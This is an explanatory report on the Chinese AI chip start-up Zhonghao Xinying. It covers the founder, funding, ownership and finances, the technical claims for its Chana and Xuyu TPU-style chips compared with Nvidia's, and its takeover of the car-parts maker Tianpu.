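# Zhonghao Xinying and its TPU-style AI chips

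## The company, its founder and its investors

Zhonghao Xinying (中昊芯英, also called CL Tech) is an AI chip designer based in Hangzhou, in China's Zhejiang province. It sells the chips, as well as Taize servers and clusters that it builds from them. The company says its first chip, Chana, entered mass production in 2023. It announced its second, Xuyu, on 30 June 2026.

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the product that made Nvidia rich. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and programmers can use them for many tasks, from drawing images to simulating the weather. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers (matrices) and add up the results. A tensor processing unit (TPU) is designed for that operation and is much less flexible than a GPU. Google built the first TPUs and coined the name, which Zhonghao Xinying uses for its own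 designs. Such chips are used for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until the model fits a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model, for example each time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

### The founder and the Google connection

The founder, chairman and general manager is Yanggong Yifan (杨龚轶凡), a Chinese citizen born in 1986 who has a master's degree in electronic engineering. His official biography is in Zhonghao Xinying's *宁波市天普橡胶科技股份有限公司要约收购报告书* (2025), the report the company had to publish when it offered to buy out the shareholders of Tianpu, a listed maker of car parts. The biography lists three earlier posts: chip development manager at Oracle, senior engineer (主任工程师) at Google, and chairman and general manager of Shenzhen Xinying Technology. It gives no dates for them and does not mention TPUs.

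The claim that Yanggong worked on Google's TPU comes from press reports. TrendForce's *China's Zhonghao Xinying Claims TPU 1.5× Faster than NVIDIA A100* (2025), which relies on the South China Morning Post, credits him with contributions to the second, third and fourth generations of the chip (v2, v3 and v4), which Google presented in 2017, 2018 and 2021. If he left around 2018 to start his own business, any work he did on v4 must have been on its early design. That is plausible, since chips take years to design, but it is a smaller role than the list of three generations suggests. TrendForce does not specify which parts he worked on.

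Zheng Hanxun, the co-founder and chief technology officer, held chip-design jobs at Oracle and at Samsung's research centre in Austin, Texas, according to TrendForce. The tender offer report confirms only that Zheng sits on the board and has permanent residence in the United States. Descriptions of a "former Google" team therefore rest largely on the other founder, the only one of the two reported to have worked there.

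The company and its directors accept legal liability for the accuracy of the tender offer report, so falsely claiming a job at Google in it would be legally risky. However, nobody outside the company appears to have checked the claim. In Tianpu's *宁波市天普橡胶科技股份有限公司董事会关于中昊芯英（杭州）科技有限公司要约收购事宜致全体股东的报告书* (2025), the board's advice to its shareholders on the offer, the independent adviser GF Securities warns that it could not verify the information about the buyer.

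### Founded in 2018 or in 2020

Zhonghao Xinying gives 2018 as its founding year, and TrendForce repeats that date. But the Hangzhou company that designs the chips, raises the money and reports the profits was established on 28 October 2020.

Two older companies could account for the difference. One is Shenzhen Xinying Technology, the firm in Yanggong's biography, for which the tender offer report gives no founding date. The other is Shanghai Xinfan Technology, a holding company that Yanggong set up in June 2018, according to a letter CSC Financial (中信建投证券, 2025) sent to the Shanghai Stock Exchange on Zhonghao Xinying's behalf. The 2018 date therefore fits Shanghai Xinfan. It had no revenue from 2022 to 2024 and about 4 million yuan of assets, but Yanggong uses it to control partnerships that own a large part of the Hangzhou company. Neither document states whether engineers, designs or patents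 moved from Shenzhen to Hangzhou. This affects how one judges the engineering, because the first chip took five years if the work began in 2018 and about three if it began in Hangzhou.

### Funding rounds and implied value

The company received its first investment two months after it was registered. CSC Financial listed every round up to the end of August 2025, which totaled 1.72 billion yuan. The last row below is a round that the company planned in November 2026.

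| Round | Date | Amount (million yuan) | Largest investors | Price per unit (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | December 2020 | 11.5 | Xiamen Daoben | – |
| Pre-A | January–July 2021 | 58.5 | Zhu Ze, Ma Xuetao (individuals) | – |
| A | June 2022 | 88 | Hangzhou Saiqidian | 65.54 |
| Pre-B | April 2023 | 190 | Kede Education | 161.13 |
| Pre-B+ | August 2023 | 50 | Hangzhou Yingheng | 221.07 |
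| B | September 2024–August 2025 | 1,321.9 | Xingluo Zhonghao, Qingdao Houji Chengming | 288.35 |
| New round (planned) | November 2026 | 350 | Gongqingcheng Jianchi Houqi | 333.59 |

The unit in the last column is one yuan of registered capital, the nominal capital in the company register, which serves here as a share. CSC Financial states the price for the B round only. The three earlier prices are calculated by dividing what an investor paid by the units it now holds. This gives 65.54 yuan for two different funds in the A round and 161.13 yuan for both Kede Education and a Hangzhou fund in the Pre-B round, so these two prices are fairly reliable. The Pre-B+ price is based on a single fund and is right only if that fund has neither bought nor sold units since.

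At the end of the B round the company had 14.99 million units, worth 4.32 billion yuan at 288.35 yuan each. The unit price had more than quadrupled between June 2022 and September 2024, then stayed the same for all five instalments of the B round, which closed over eleven months. Almost a year after signing, the lead investor, Xingluo Zhonghao, still owed 50 million of its first 250 million yuan. By then the shareholders had allowed the company to spend B-round money on buying Tianpu. Investors in every round had also obtained clauses requiring the company to buy back their stakes if it fails to list by the end of 2026, though most later agreed to waive them.

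No new capital came in for more than a year after that, and the number of units was the same in November 2026 as in November 2025. The company then lined up six investors for another 350 million yuan. Aibulu (艾布鲁), a listed environmental company from Hunan, disclosed the plan in its notice *关于放弃参股公司增资优先认购权暨关联交易的公告* (2026), in which it gave up its subsidiary's right to take part. The investors would receive 1.049 million new units, which values the company at 5.0 billion yuan before the investment and 5.35 billion after it. The terms still depended on signed agreements.

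Four of the six funds making the purchase were set up in 2026, and three of those four have only slightly more capital than they are due to pay, so their managers probably formed them for this purchase. The largest contributor, Gongqingcheng Jianchi Houqi, has agreed to put in 100 million yuan but has a registered capital of 67 million, so it will have to find the rest.

### Who owns the company

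Zhonghao Xinying has 47 shareholders, none with a majority. Yanggong controls 32.9955% of the capital. He holds 7.11% in his own name and the rest through three partnerships, the largest of which, Hangzhou Gouyi, has 16.47%. He also nominates four of the seven directors. His economic interest is smaller, roughly 26% when calculated from the percentages in the tender offer report, because other people have money in the partnerships and, since September 2025, in Shanghai Xinfan, which is above them in the ownership chain. The planned round would reduce the stake he controls to about 30.8%.

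Two listed companies, Aibulu and Kede Education, also have stakes. Aibulu's subsidiary Xingluo Zhonghao holds 9.73%, and Aibulu's chairman, Zhong Rubo, sits on the board. Xingluo nearly lost its right to that seat when new investors diluted its holding below the required threshold in May 2025. In August it spent another 165 million yuan to get back above the threshold, 90 million on new units and 75 million on existing units that two earlier holders sold at a discount of about 7%. Aibulu supplied 90 million yuan of this and an outside investor, Chongqing Yongrui, supplied 75 million, so Aibulu's shareholders own only part of the 9.73%. Kede Education, a Suzhou company listed in Shenzhen, holds 5.41%. It paid 110 million yuan for new units in 2023 and another 20 million to Yanggong, Hangzhou Gouyi and one other holder for existing ones.

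Ownership among the smaller shareholders is more concentrated than it appears, because a few managers run several funds each. Huaxia Hengtian Capital manages four of the shareholders, which together own 8.9%, almost as much as Xingluo. Beijing Houji Jingqiao manages two more, which together own 6.4%.

State money plays a modest part as far as the filings reveal it. CSC Financial describes three funds with such ties, all of which arrived in the B round:

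| Fund | Connection | Paid (million yuan) | Stake before the planned round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Heshun Haoxin | a subsidiary of Hangzhou Gaoxin Jintou, a local-government investment group, manages the parent fund | 100 | 2.31% |
| Zhongxiao Zhepu (Shanghai) | its partners are mainly state institutions and enterprises; Zheshang Venture Capital manages it | 30 | 0.69% |
| Hangzhou Jintou Zhiheng | its manager belongs to Hangzhou Financial Investment Group, which the city owns | 20 | 0.46% |

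The three state-linked funds together hold 3.47% of the company. They supplied 150 million yuan, or 8.7% of everything raised up to August 2025. Their stake is smaller than their share of the funding because they invested late and paid the highest price. These figures are minimums, because CSC Financial described the three funds only because they had refused to waive their buyback rights, and it did not discuss the backers of the investors who agreed. Some of those investors may well have public money too. Yanggong would still be in charge if the state-linked share were several times as large.

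### Revenue and profit

The tender offer report gives the company's results for 2022 to 2024. CSC Financial gives the results for the first half of 2025, and Aibulu gives the later ones. Auditors have examined the 2025 accounts but not the 2026 accounts.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit | Liabilities | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81.7 | −43.0 | 15.5 | 96.7 |
| 2023 | 485.2 | 81.3 | 226.1 | 416.4 |
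| 2024 | 598.0 | 85.9 | 299.7 | 1,270.9 |
| January–June 2025 | 102.3 | −143.7 | 236.5 | 1,466.1 |
| 2025, full year | 876.5 | 132.5 | 1,308.3 | 1,957.8 |
| January–September 2026 | 22.6 | −437.3 | 1,876.8 | 1,511.4 |

Sales rose almost sixfold in 2023, when the company says Chana went into mass production, then by 23% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. A profit in a chip start-up's third full year is unusual, because developing a large chip generally costs far more than the first sales bring in.

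The loss in the first half of 2025 worried the exchange less than it might have, because the company explained that its revenue is seasonal and falls mostly in the second half. CSC Financial adds that the company also lost money in the first halves of 2023 and 2024 but finished both years in profit. The revenue figures show the same seasonal pattern. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was 87.65% higher than a year earlier, which puts the first half of 2024 at about 55 million yuan, or 9% of that year's total. In 2025 the first half's share was 12%, and the second half brought in 774 million yuan of revenue and 276 million of profit. CSC Financial does not explain why sales of AI chips would be seasonal. A few large contracts with delivery towards the end of the year would produce the same pattern, and would make any single year's result depend on very few customers.

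Customers also seem to pay slowly. At the end of August 2025 they owed the company 500 million yuan, equal to five-sixths of its 2024 revenue. Some of this may have come from sales in July and August, for which there are no separate figures.

Seasonal sales explain the 2026 figures much less well. Revenue in the first nine months was 22.6 million yuan, less than half that of the first six months of 2024, and the loss was three times that of the first half of 2025. To match its 2025 revenue, the company would need 854 million yuan in the last quarter. The figures evidently exclude Tianpu, which alone had revenue of 230 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, so they describe the chip business. Aibulu gives no reason for the low revenue. Buyers may have been waiting for Xuyu, they may have taken delivery in late 2025 of what they would otherwise have ordered in 2026, or the company may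 have lost them.

The company's liabilities rose by more than a billion yuan in the second half of 2025, when it bought into Tianpu, and by September 2026 they had reached 55% of its assets, up from 19% at the end of 2024. The six new investors are still due to pay 16% more per unit than the B-round investors did. Aibulu justifies the price by citing the previous round, the company's actual operations and the valuations of comparable companies, though the operations in 2026 can hardly have raised it.

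## How the Chana and Xuyu chips and Taize clusters work

A chip uses far less time and energy to multiply two numbers than to fetch them from memory, and a large neural network needs billions of numbers for every word it produces. Google's engineers designed the TPU to fetch each number once and use it many times by passing it through a *systolic array*, a grid of small units that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours.

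### How a TPU multiplies matrices

Suppose one layer of a network has a 2×2 matrix of weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs), with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The layer receives two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8). For the first input, it calculates 5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 5×2 + 6×4 = 34. The same calculation for the second input gives 31 and 46.

The chip loads each weight in a 2×2 matrix into the unit at the same position in a 2×2 grid, where it stays. The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row one step later. At each step, a unit multiplies the number arriving from its left by its own weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the input number to the right and the new sum down.

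| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | – |
| 3 | – | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The finished sums, in bold, leave the grid at the bottom. The chip has read eight numbers from memory for eight multiplications. A processor that fetched both numbers from memory for every multiplication would have made 16 reads. The reduction in reads grows with the size of the grid. Google's first TPU had 256×256 units, so each input number took part in 256 multiplications after a single read.

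However, the units in the grid are idle for part of the time. In four steps, the four units did eight multiplications out of a possible 16. The loss is negligible when thousands of inputs follow one after another, but a large grid with little to process wastes most of its capacity.

A GPU splits the same job among thousands of threads, small programs that run in parallel and read their numbers from registers and shared caches. This requires more control circuitry and moves more data, but the threads can run almost any calculation. GPUs have become more like TPUs since 2017, when Nvidia began building matrix units called tensor cores into its data-centre GPUs. The A100, its main AI chip of 2020, has 432 tensor cores and 6,912 general cores, according to a comparison of AI chips by ZOMI. The tensor cores account for most of its speed on neural networks. According to figures erek quoted in *China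 debuts first 7nm data center GPU to rival Nvidia AMD*, the A100 reaches 78 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic without the tensor cores and 312 with them.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup founded by Google engineer* explains that specialised chips gain efficiency by leaving out circuits that their main task does not need. As a result, they run graphics, many simulations, and programs with a lot of branching badly or not at all. If researchers moved to models that relied less on matrix multiplication, TPU owners might need new chips, whereas GPU owners could rewrite their software.

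Huafu Securities' *TPU* (2024) credits Google's chips with more performance per watt than GPUs and better use of large clusters. It attributes part of this to Google's optical chips for connecting clusters and to the close fit with TensorFlow, Google's AI software. Adopting the grid does not give another company those optical chips or that fit with TensorFlow.

### What the company has disclosed about its design

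Zhonghao Xinying describes its chips mostly in general terms. Its brochure, CL Tech's *Leading the Future of AI With TPU-Driven AI Accelerator*, mentions "multi-dimensional" units that reuse data, several levels of on-chip memory, and chiplets, which are separate pieces of silicon that work together as one chip. In an interview with Ruan Runsheng of the Securities Times (2026), Yanggong said that Xuyu has a new way of scheduling the flow of data through its systolic array. Xuyu also has two chiplets on one base, joined by a link the company designed, according to JRJ's *中昊芯英新一代全自研TPU芯片“须臾”亮相WAIC，加速国产AI算力从“可用”迈向“好用”* (金融界, 2026), which covers the forum where the company first showed the chip to the industry. None of these sources gives the size, number or clock speed of the systolic arrays, all of which an outsider would need to work out the peak speed from the design.

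The company also claims to own the whole design. Many chip companies license their instruction set, the basic commands a chip understands, and ready-made circuit blocks known as IP cores. Yanggong said his chips use the company's own versions of both and "rely on no foreign technology licences", according to a South China Morning Post article that Nenni reposted as *AI start-up offers local alternative to Google's TPU*. Tom's Hardware extended this claim to components and fabrication, which Yanggong does not mention in the quoted remarks. The company had not named its manufacturer at the time.

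### Chana against Nvidia's A100

Chana took more than four years to develop, according to CL Tech's brochure, so work on it must have started before the Hangzhou company existed. The brochure also lists an earlier chip, Zhurong, which was designed for inference and completed in 2022, the year before Chana went into mass production.

The company has given different accounts of Chana's advantages over Nvidia. The press statement and speech in this table come from the article Nenni reposted. Only the press statement names the A100, while the brochure and speech refer to leading foreign GPUs.

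| | Press statement | Brochure | Yanggong's speech, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | up to 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Energy or power | 30% less | 30% less for the chip, half for a server | 25% less |
| Cost per unit of compute | 42% of Nvidia's | 50% | – |

Tom's Hardware described the cost figure as "42% more efficient" in its headline, but the claim was about price and implies nothing about energy use. If a unit of compute costs 42% of what it costs on an Nvidia chip, a buyer gets 2.4 times as much compute for the same money.

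TrendForce, citing the Chinese financial site EastMoney, reports that Chana is made on a 12 nm process. The A100 uses a 7 nm process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with denser, more efficient transistors, so matching an A100 at 12 nm would be a considerable achievement. In his speech, Yanggong called his process "an order of magnitude lower" than that of the leading foreign GPUs, but the gap between 12 and 7 nm is one or two generations.

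Whether Chana is 1.5 times as fast as the A100 depends on the number format, since chips work faster with shorter numbers. In the 16-bit formats commonly used for training, the A100 peaks at 312 TFLOPS. The brochure gives no 16-bit figure for Chana, but one can be estimated from the company's claims for its successor, Xuyu. The company rates Xuyu at 896 TFLOPS in "mixed precision", which usually means 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit sums, and calls this three times Chana's performance. A third of 896 is 299, slightly less than the A100's peak. Even if the company rounded up from 2.5 times, Chana would reach 358 TFLOPS, or 1.15 times the A100's peak.

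The brochure links the 1.5 figure to TF32, a longer and more precise format that Nvidia introduced with the A100. Chana's stated TF32 peak is 204 TFLOPS and the A100's is 156. That ratio of 1.31 accounts for only about three-fifths of the advertised advantage. The rest could come from tests on real models, where a chip that keeps its computing units busier can beat one with a higher peak, but the brochure reports no such tests.

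### Xuyu against newer Nvidia chips

The company's announcement of Xuyu, published by CNFOL as *中昊芯英正式发布新一代高性能TPU AI专用算力芯片“须臾”* (中金在线, 2026), lists the chip at 896 TFLOPS in mixed precision, 1,792 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) in 8-bit inference and 600 watts. Fu Lili's article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *我国企业自主研发TPU芯片“须臾”发布* (付丽丽, 2026), gives the same figures but no independent measurements.

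Comparisons with Nvidia need care because Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity". These figures assume that half the weights are zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip those multiplications and doubles its rated speed. ZOMI lists the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, at 2,000 TFLOPS with sparsity, but its peak without sparsity is about 989. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists about 180,000 TFLOPS for Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system, or about 2,500 per GPU.

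| Chip | Year | 16-bit peak (TFLOPS) | Power (watts) | TFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |
| Chana | 2023 | about 299 (derived) | – | – |
| Nvidia GPU in the GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Xuyu | 2026 | 896 | 600 | 1.49 |

On paper, Xuyu has 91% of the H100's peak performance and is 6% more efficient, but it came four years later. Each GPU in the GB200 is 2.8 times as fast as Xuyu and 40% more efficient. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that the next generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200's generation, though that gain may not apply to 16-bit arithmetic. The comparisons with Xuyu assume that its stated peak of 896 TFLOPS does not rely on sparsity. The launch text does not specify this, and if the figure does include sparsity, Xuyu's real peak is 448 TFLOPS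 and its efficiency is close to the A100's.

The company also claims that Xuyu needs half the power of conventional chips with the same performance. This fits the A100 but not the H100. A100s delivering 896 TFLOPS would draw about 1,150 watts, and Xuyu draws 600, or 52% of that. The company claims a saving of only 20% for a whole server, so it must have used a different comparison there. If it had used the same one, the server's processors, fans and other parts would have to draw about 14 kilowatts, three times as much as its eight AI chips.

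The company's claim that Chana saves 30% against the A100 seems to conflict with another of its statements. JRJ reports, from a talk by the chief technology officer Zheng Hanxun, that Xuyu tripled performance without a marked rise in power. If so, Chana used about 600 watts for about 299 TFLOPS, which is less efficient than the A100. To save 30% at peak, Chana would have to draw roughly 270 watts in 16-bit work or 370 in TF32, and Xuyu would then draw at least 60% more power than Chana. One of the two statements is wrong, unless Chana does much better in use than its peak figures suggest.

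In the Securities Times interview, Yanggong attributed at least a factor of 1.5 of the improvement to the new architecture. That leaves a factor of two, which the pair of chiplets could explain if Chana had only one chiplet for computation. A newer manufacturing process could also explain part of it. He also said that customers, whom he did not name, had tried the new servers and got more than three times the performance at a slightly higher price, and more than twice as many tokens (words or parts of words) for the same money.

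The most important missing figures are for memory. CNFOL's launch text includes claims of large increases in memory and on-chip connection speed, but no numbers for either. When a chatbot answers a prompt, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which suits a systolic array. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Memory matters most at this stage because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token.

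For a model with 32 billion one-byte parameters, generating a token requires about 64 billion operations, which Xuyu could finish in 0.04 milliseconds at its 8-bit peak. Reading the 32 gigabytes of weights takes 16 milliseconds at 2 terabytes per second, roughly the memory bandwidth of the larger A100. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users with each read of the weights, but a buyer who knows only the 1,792 TOPS still cannot estimate how fast Xuyu will answer. The omission of memory bandwidth is hard to excuse because, in the Securities Times interview, Yanggong presented cheap inference with very long prompts as Xuyu's main purpose and said that it supports running prefill and decoding on separate chips.

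No independent benchmark of Chana or Xuyu appears to exist.

 

### Taize and trillion-parameter models

Taize servers hold eight chips each, and the company links them into clusters. A first-generation cluster connects up to 1,024 Chana chips. CL Tech's brochure lists its TF32 performance as more than 400 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS), although 1,024 chips at 204 TFLOPS each add up to 209 PFLOPS. The higher figure includes sparsity, according to CL Tech's description of one customer's cluster. The company also claims in the brochure that its clusters have "dozens of times" the performance of GPU clusters. Since a Chana is roughly on a par with an A100, that can be true only if the GPU cluster is much smaller.

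A Taize 2.0 server combines two ordinary processors with eight Xuyu chips, and its stated 7.168 PFLOPS is eight times 896 TFLOPS. Up to 2,048 chips can form one directly linked group, or supernode. The company connects them in a 3D torus, a block in which each chip links to six neighbours and the chips on one face connect to those on the opposite face. In a block of 8×16×16 chips, for example, a message needs at most 20 hops, compared with 37 without the links between faces.

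In the article that Nenni reposted, the company says that Taize clusters of Chana chips can train models with a trillion parameters, but its brochure mentions only hundreds of billions. The claim can be roughly tested by calculating how much computation such training needs. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to calculate the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

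At 40% of peak, a good rate for a large cluster, 1,024 Chana chips would perform 1,024 × 299 trillion × 0.4, or about 1.22 × 10¹⁷, operations per second. The same calculation for 2,048 Xuyu chips gives 7.34 × 10¹⁷.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.98 × 10²⁴ |
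| Time on 1,024 Chana chips | 31 years | 9 months |
| Time on 2,048 Xuyu chips | 5 years | 47 days |

Training a dense model of this size is not feasible on either cluster. A mixture-of-experts model is feasible in theory, slowly with Chana and quite comfortably with Xuyu. Memory need not prevent it, since training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 gigabytes per chip across 1,024 chips, plus room for intermediate results. The assumption that the clusters reach 40% of peak performance is doubtful, because mixture-of-experts models send a lot of data between chips and the company has not shown what share its clusters reach.

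Yanggong's own claims were more cautious than those in the launch text. A week after the launch, he listed very large models and clusters of ten thousand chips among his medium- and long-term goals. According to JRJ's account of the company's forum, no Chinese chip maker can yet take very large models from training through inference without high-end foreign GPUs.

### Customers and models

The best-documented cluster is in Shangrao, Jiangxi province, where CL Tech delivered 128 servers with 1,024 Chana chips in late 2024, according to its brochure. The customer was hardly independent of the company, because one subsidiary of Aibulu financed the centre together with a local development zone, and another owns 9.73% of Zhonghao Xinying.

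Shenzhen Unicom, a branch of one of China's three big telecoms operators, opened a training and inference centre with Taize clusters in September 2024. At Zhejiang University, the IT company Taiji and Zhonghao Xinying installed Taize servers for research and for courses in machine learning and data science. According to the brochure, this saved more than half the cost of imported servers. CNFOL's launch text also lists Tianjin Mobile as a customer but gives no details. In July 2026, Hangzhou Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE and Zhonghao Xinying completed a cluster of about a thousand chips in Hangzhou, but JRJ does not specify which chip it uses.

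These accounts show that customers have installed the hardware, but they don't cover how heavily it is used, how often it fails or which models customers have trained on it.

Most of the company's published work with well-known models is porting, which means adapting a finished model's operations to the new chip so that it gives the same answers there. This is far easier than training, which needs many times more computation and a cluster that runs for weeks without losing its progress. The company has ported Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-VL, which handles images as well as text, and reports porting models from Alibaba's Qwen family, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. It also reports support for PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, and for two popular training tools, DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM.

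Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a modest amount of new data, falls between running a model and training one from scratch. The company's own models for finance, education and healthcare seem to be at least partly fine-tuned. CL Tech's brochure calls its models "pre-trained" and self-developed, but it describes a set of medical examples for fine-tuning and, for the education model, a "low-rank" technique of the kind developers use to adapt existing models with little computing power. It does not give the models' sizes, their training data or the chips that trained them. There appears to be no public record of a large model trained from scratch on Taize.

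## The takeover of Tianpu and the company's own listing

The buyback clauses in Zhonghao Xinying's funding contracts let investors demand their money back if the company did not list by 31 December 2026. B-round investors could also do so if its net profits for 2024 and 2025 totaled less than 200 million yuan. A few rarer events, such as a serious loss of core staff, would also trigger the clauses. The clauses covered 1.73 billion yuan, not counting any interest.

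In September 2025 CSC Financial, the company's adviser on the Tianpu purchase, disclosed which investors had given up these rights:

| Investor | Amount (million yuan) | Listing clause | Profit clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 investors | 1,067.5 | waived | waived where it applied |
| Xingluo Zhonghao | 348.0 | waiver pending | waiver pending (340.0) |
| Kede Education | 130.7 | waiver pending | – |
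| Three state-linked funds | 150.0 | refused | refused |
| Zhu Ze and one Hangzhou fund | 35.0 | refused | – |

If the Tianpu deal had failed, the 36 waivers would have lapsed and the clauses would have come back into force. The deal closed in December 2025, so the waivers should still hold.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange asked whether the company could afford to repay the others. In its calculation, the company assumed that profit would grow by 10%, from 85.9 million yuan in 2024 to 94.5 million in 2025. The two years would then total about 180 million, below the 200 million threshold. Yet the company also said it expected to meet the profit condition at its current rate of growth. To do so, it needed 114 million in 2025, a third more than in 2024.

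It earned 132.5 million, bringing the two-year total to 218 million. The company seems to have met the condition with 18 million to spare, but it does not appear to have confirmed this publicly, and the contracts may define profit more narrowly.

The listing condition is a bigger problem. If no more investors signed waivers, the company would face claims of 664 million yuan at the start of 2027. It calculated that it would have 667 million to pay them:

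- 147 million left after the takeover
- 322 million in bank loans that it expected to renew
- 94.5 million in profit for 2025
- 104 million in profit for 2026

The first item counted the 500 million yuan that customers owed as if they had already paid it. The last item was badly wrong, since the company lost 437 million in the first nine months of 2026. With the actual results, the same calculation gives about 164 million yuan, less than the 185 million that the five refusing investors could claim. This estimate is rough, because a loss is not the same as cash spent and the company has since arranged another 350 million from new investors. No public record appears to show whether Xingluo and Kede signed their waivers or whether any of the five changed their minds.

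### How the buyers took control

Tianpu, based in Ningbo, makes rubber hoses and seals, mainly for petrol cars. It listed in Shanghai in 2020 and made a profit of 33 million yuan in 2024. Its owner, You Jianyi, controlled it through a parent company, Tianpu Holding. On 21 August 2025 he agreed to hand over control to three buyers: Zhonghao Xinying, a new partnership called Hainan Xinfan, and a private investor, Fang Donghui.

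The buyers first bought Tianpu shares at 23.98 yuan each from You and companies connected with him. They then put new capital into Tianpu Holding, which still owned 49.54% of Tianpu. The amounts come from CSC Financial and the stakes from the tender offer report.

| Buyer | Tianpu shares (million yuan) | New capital for the parent (million yuan) | Total (million yuan) | Direct stake in Tianpu | Stake in the parent |
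|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhonghao Xinying | 345.6 | 618.9 | 964.5 | 10.75% | 30.52% |
| Hainan Xinfan | – | 395.2 | 395.2 | – | 19.49% |
| Fang Donghui | 257.2 | 506.7 | 764.0 | 8.00% | 24.99% |
| All three | 602.9 | 1,520.8 | 2,123.7 | 18.75% | 75% |

The buyers control 68.29% of Tianpu, 49.54% through its parent and 18.75% directly. You Jianyi kept 25% of the parent and 6.71% of Tianpu.

Of the 2.12 billion yuan, 82% went to the parent, in which the buyers would own three-quarters. The parent received 1.52 billion in new capital and 214 million for Tianpu shares that it sold to Zhonghao Xinying.

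Hainan Xinfan put in the least money but has the deciding vote in Tianpu Holding, because Zhonghao Xinying and Fang agreed to vote with it. They also agreed to vote their own Tianpu shares with Tianpu Holding. Yanggong runs Hainan Xinfan through his holding company, Shanghai Xinfan. Nearly all of Hainan Xinfan's capital came from existing Zhonghao Xinying investors and people connected with them. They put about 199 million yuan directly into the partnership and the same amount into Shanghai Xinfan, which passed it on. Two Zhonghao Xinying managers added 2 million yuan.

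Yanggong contributed nothing directly to the purchase, according to CSC Financial. Multiplying the stakes along the ownership chain gives him an economic interest of roughly 11% in Tianpu, although he controls 68%. He holds that control through Hainan Xinfan, not through Zhonghao Xinying. This would explain why the chip company's accounts seem to omit Tianpu.

The exchange asked why Fang had supplied 36% of the money without gaining control. His family business is in Wenling, where Zhonghao Xinying set up a subsidiary in February 2025. He met Yanggong at events for entrepreneurs. He has invested in about ten semiconductor companies, including the chip-packaging firm SJ Semiconductor. CSC Financial examined both men's bank records and reported finding no hidden agreement between them.

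Zhonghao Xinying originally planned to borrow part of its share of the takeover's cost by pledging the Tianpu stock to a bank. After the exchange asked about the loan, the company announced that it would use only its own funds. Those funds still included some borrowed money. The company's bank loans were 322 million yuan in late August, but its total liabilities at the end of June were only 237 million, so it must have borrowed at least 85 million in between. The takeover cost it the equivalent of 73% of what it had raised in the B round, money that a chip designer would normally spend on its next chip.

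### Why almost nobody accepted the tender offer

Anyone who gains control of more than 30% of a listed Chinese company must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders, at no less than the highest price the buyer paid in the previous six months. Zhonghao Xinying therefore had to offer 23.98 yuan a share before the new capital could go into Tianpu Holding. The offer ran from 20 November to 19 December 2025 and covered 33.52 million shares, which would have cost 804 million yuan.

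The price was slightly above the market average when the parties agreed on it in August. On 26 November Tianpu's shares closed at 140.36 yuan, according to its notice *股票交易异常波动暨股票交易风险提示性公告* (天普股份, 2025), so anyone who accepted the offer would have given up 83% of the market value. Five accounts had tendered 3,700 shares by 25 November. The news service Zhitong Caijing (智通財經, 2025) reported that three shareholders sold 201 shares in the end, so most of the tendered shares had been withdrawn. According to Tianpu's annual report for 2025 (天普股份, 2026), Zhonghao Xinying held 14,413,801 shares at the end of the year, 201 more than it had bought from You's side. It paid 4,820 yuan for the extra shares.

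This suited the buyers, because the cash calculation for the exchange had left out the cost of the offer. A successful offer could also have ended Tianpu's listing, because outside shareholders held exactly 25% of the company, the minimum the exchange requires. After the sale of 201 shares, their stake still rounded to 25.00%, and Tianpu announced that it met the listing rules.

Yanggong gained control of Tianpu on 22 December 2025, once the buyers had paid in the new capital and completed the registration, according to a company notice carried by the brokerage Webull. A week later, Tianpu nominated him and two colleagues, Li Chenling and Kang Xiao, for its board, Zhitong Caijing reported. By April 2026, Yanggong was signing Tianpu's accounts as head of the company. Zhonghao Xinying's finance director and board secretary also held those jobs at Tianpu.

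### The share price and the investigation

Tianpu's shares rose by the daily limit on 15 trading days in a row between 22 August and 23 September 2025. By 26 November they had gained 427%, and Tianpu was worth 18.8 billion yuan, more than four times the value investors had put on Zhonghao Xinying. The shares traded at 579 times earnings, against about 30 for the car-parts industry. Tianpu warned investors that the price no longer reflected the state of its business and could fall quickly. Outside investors held only a quarter of the shares, so a modest number of buyers could move the price a long way.

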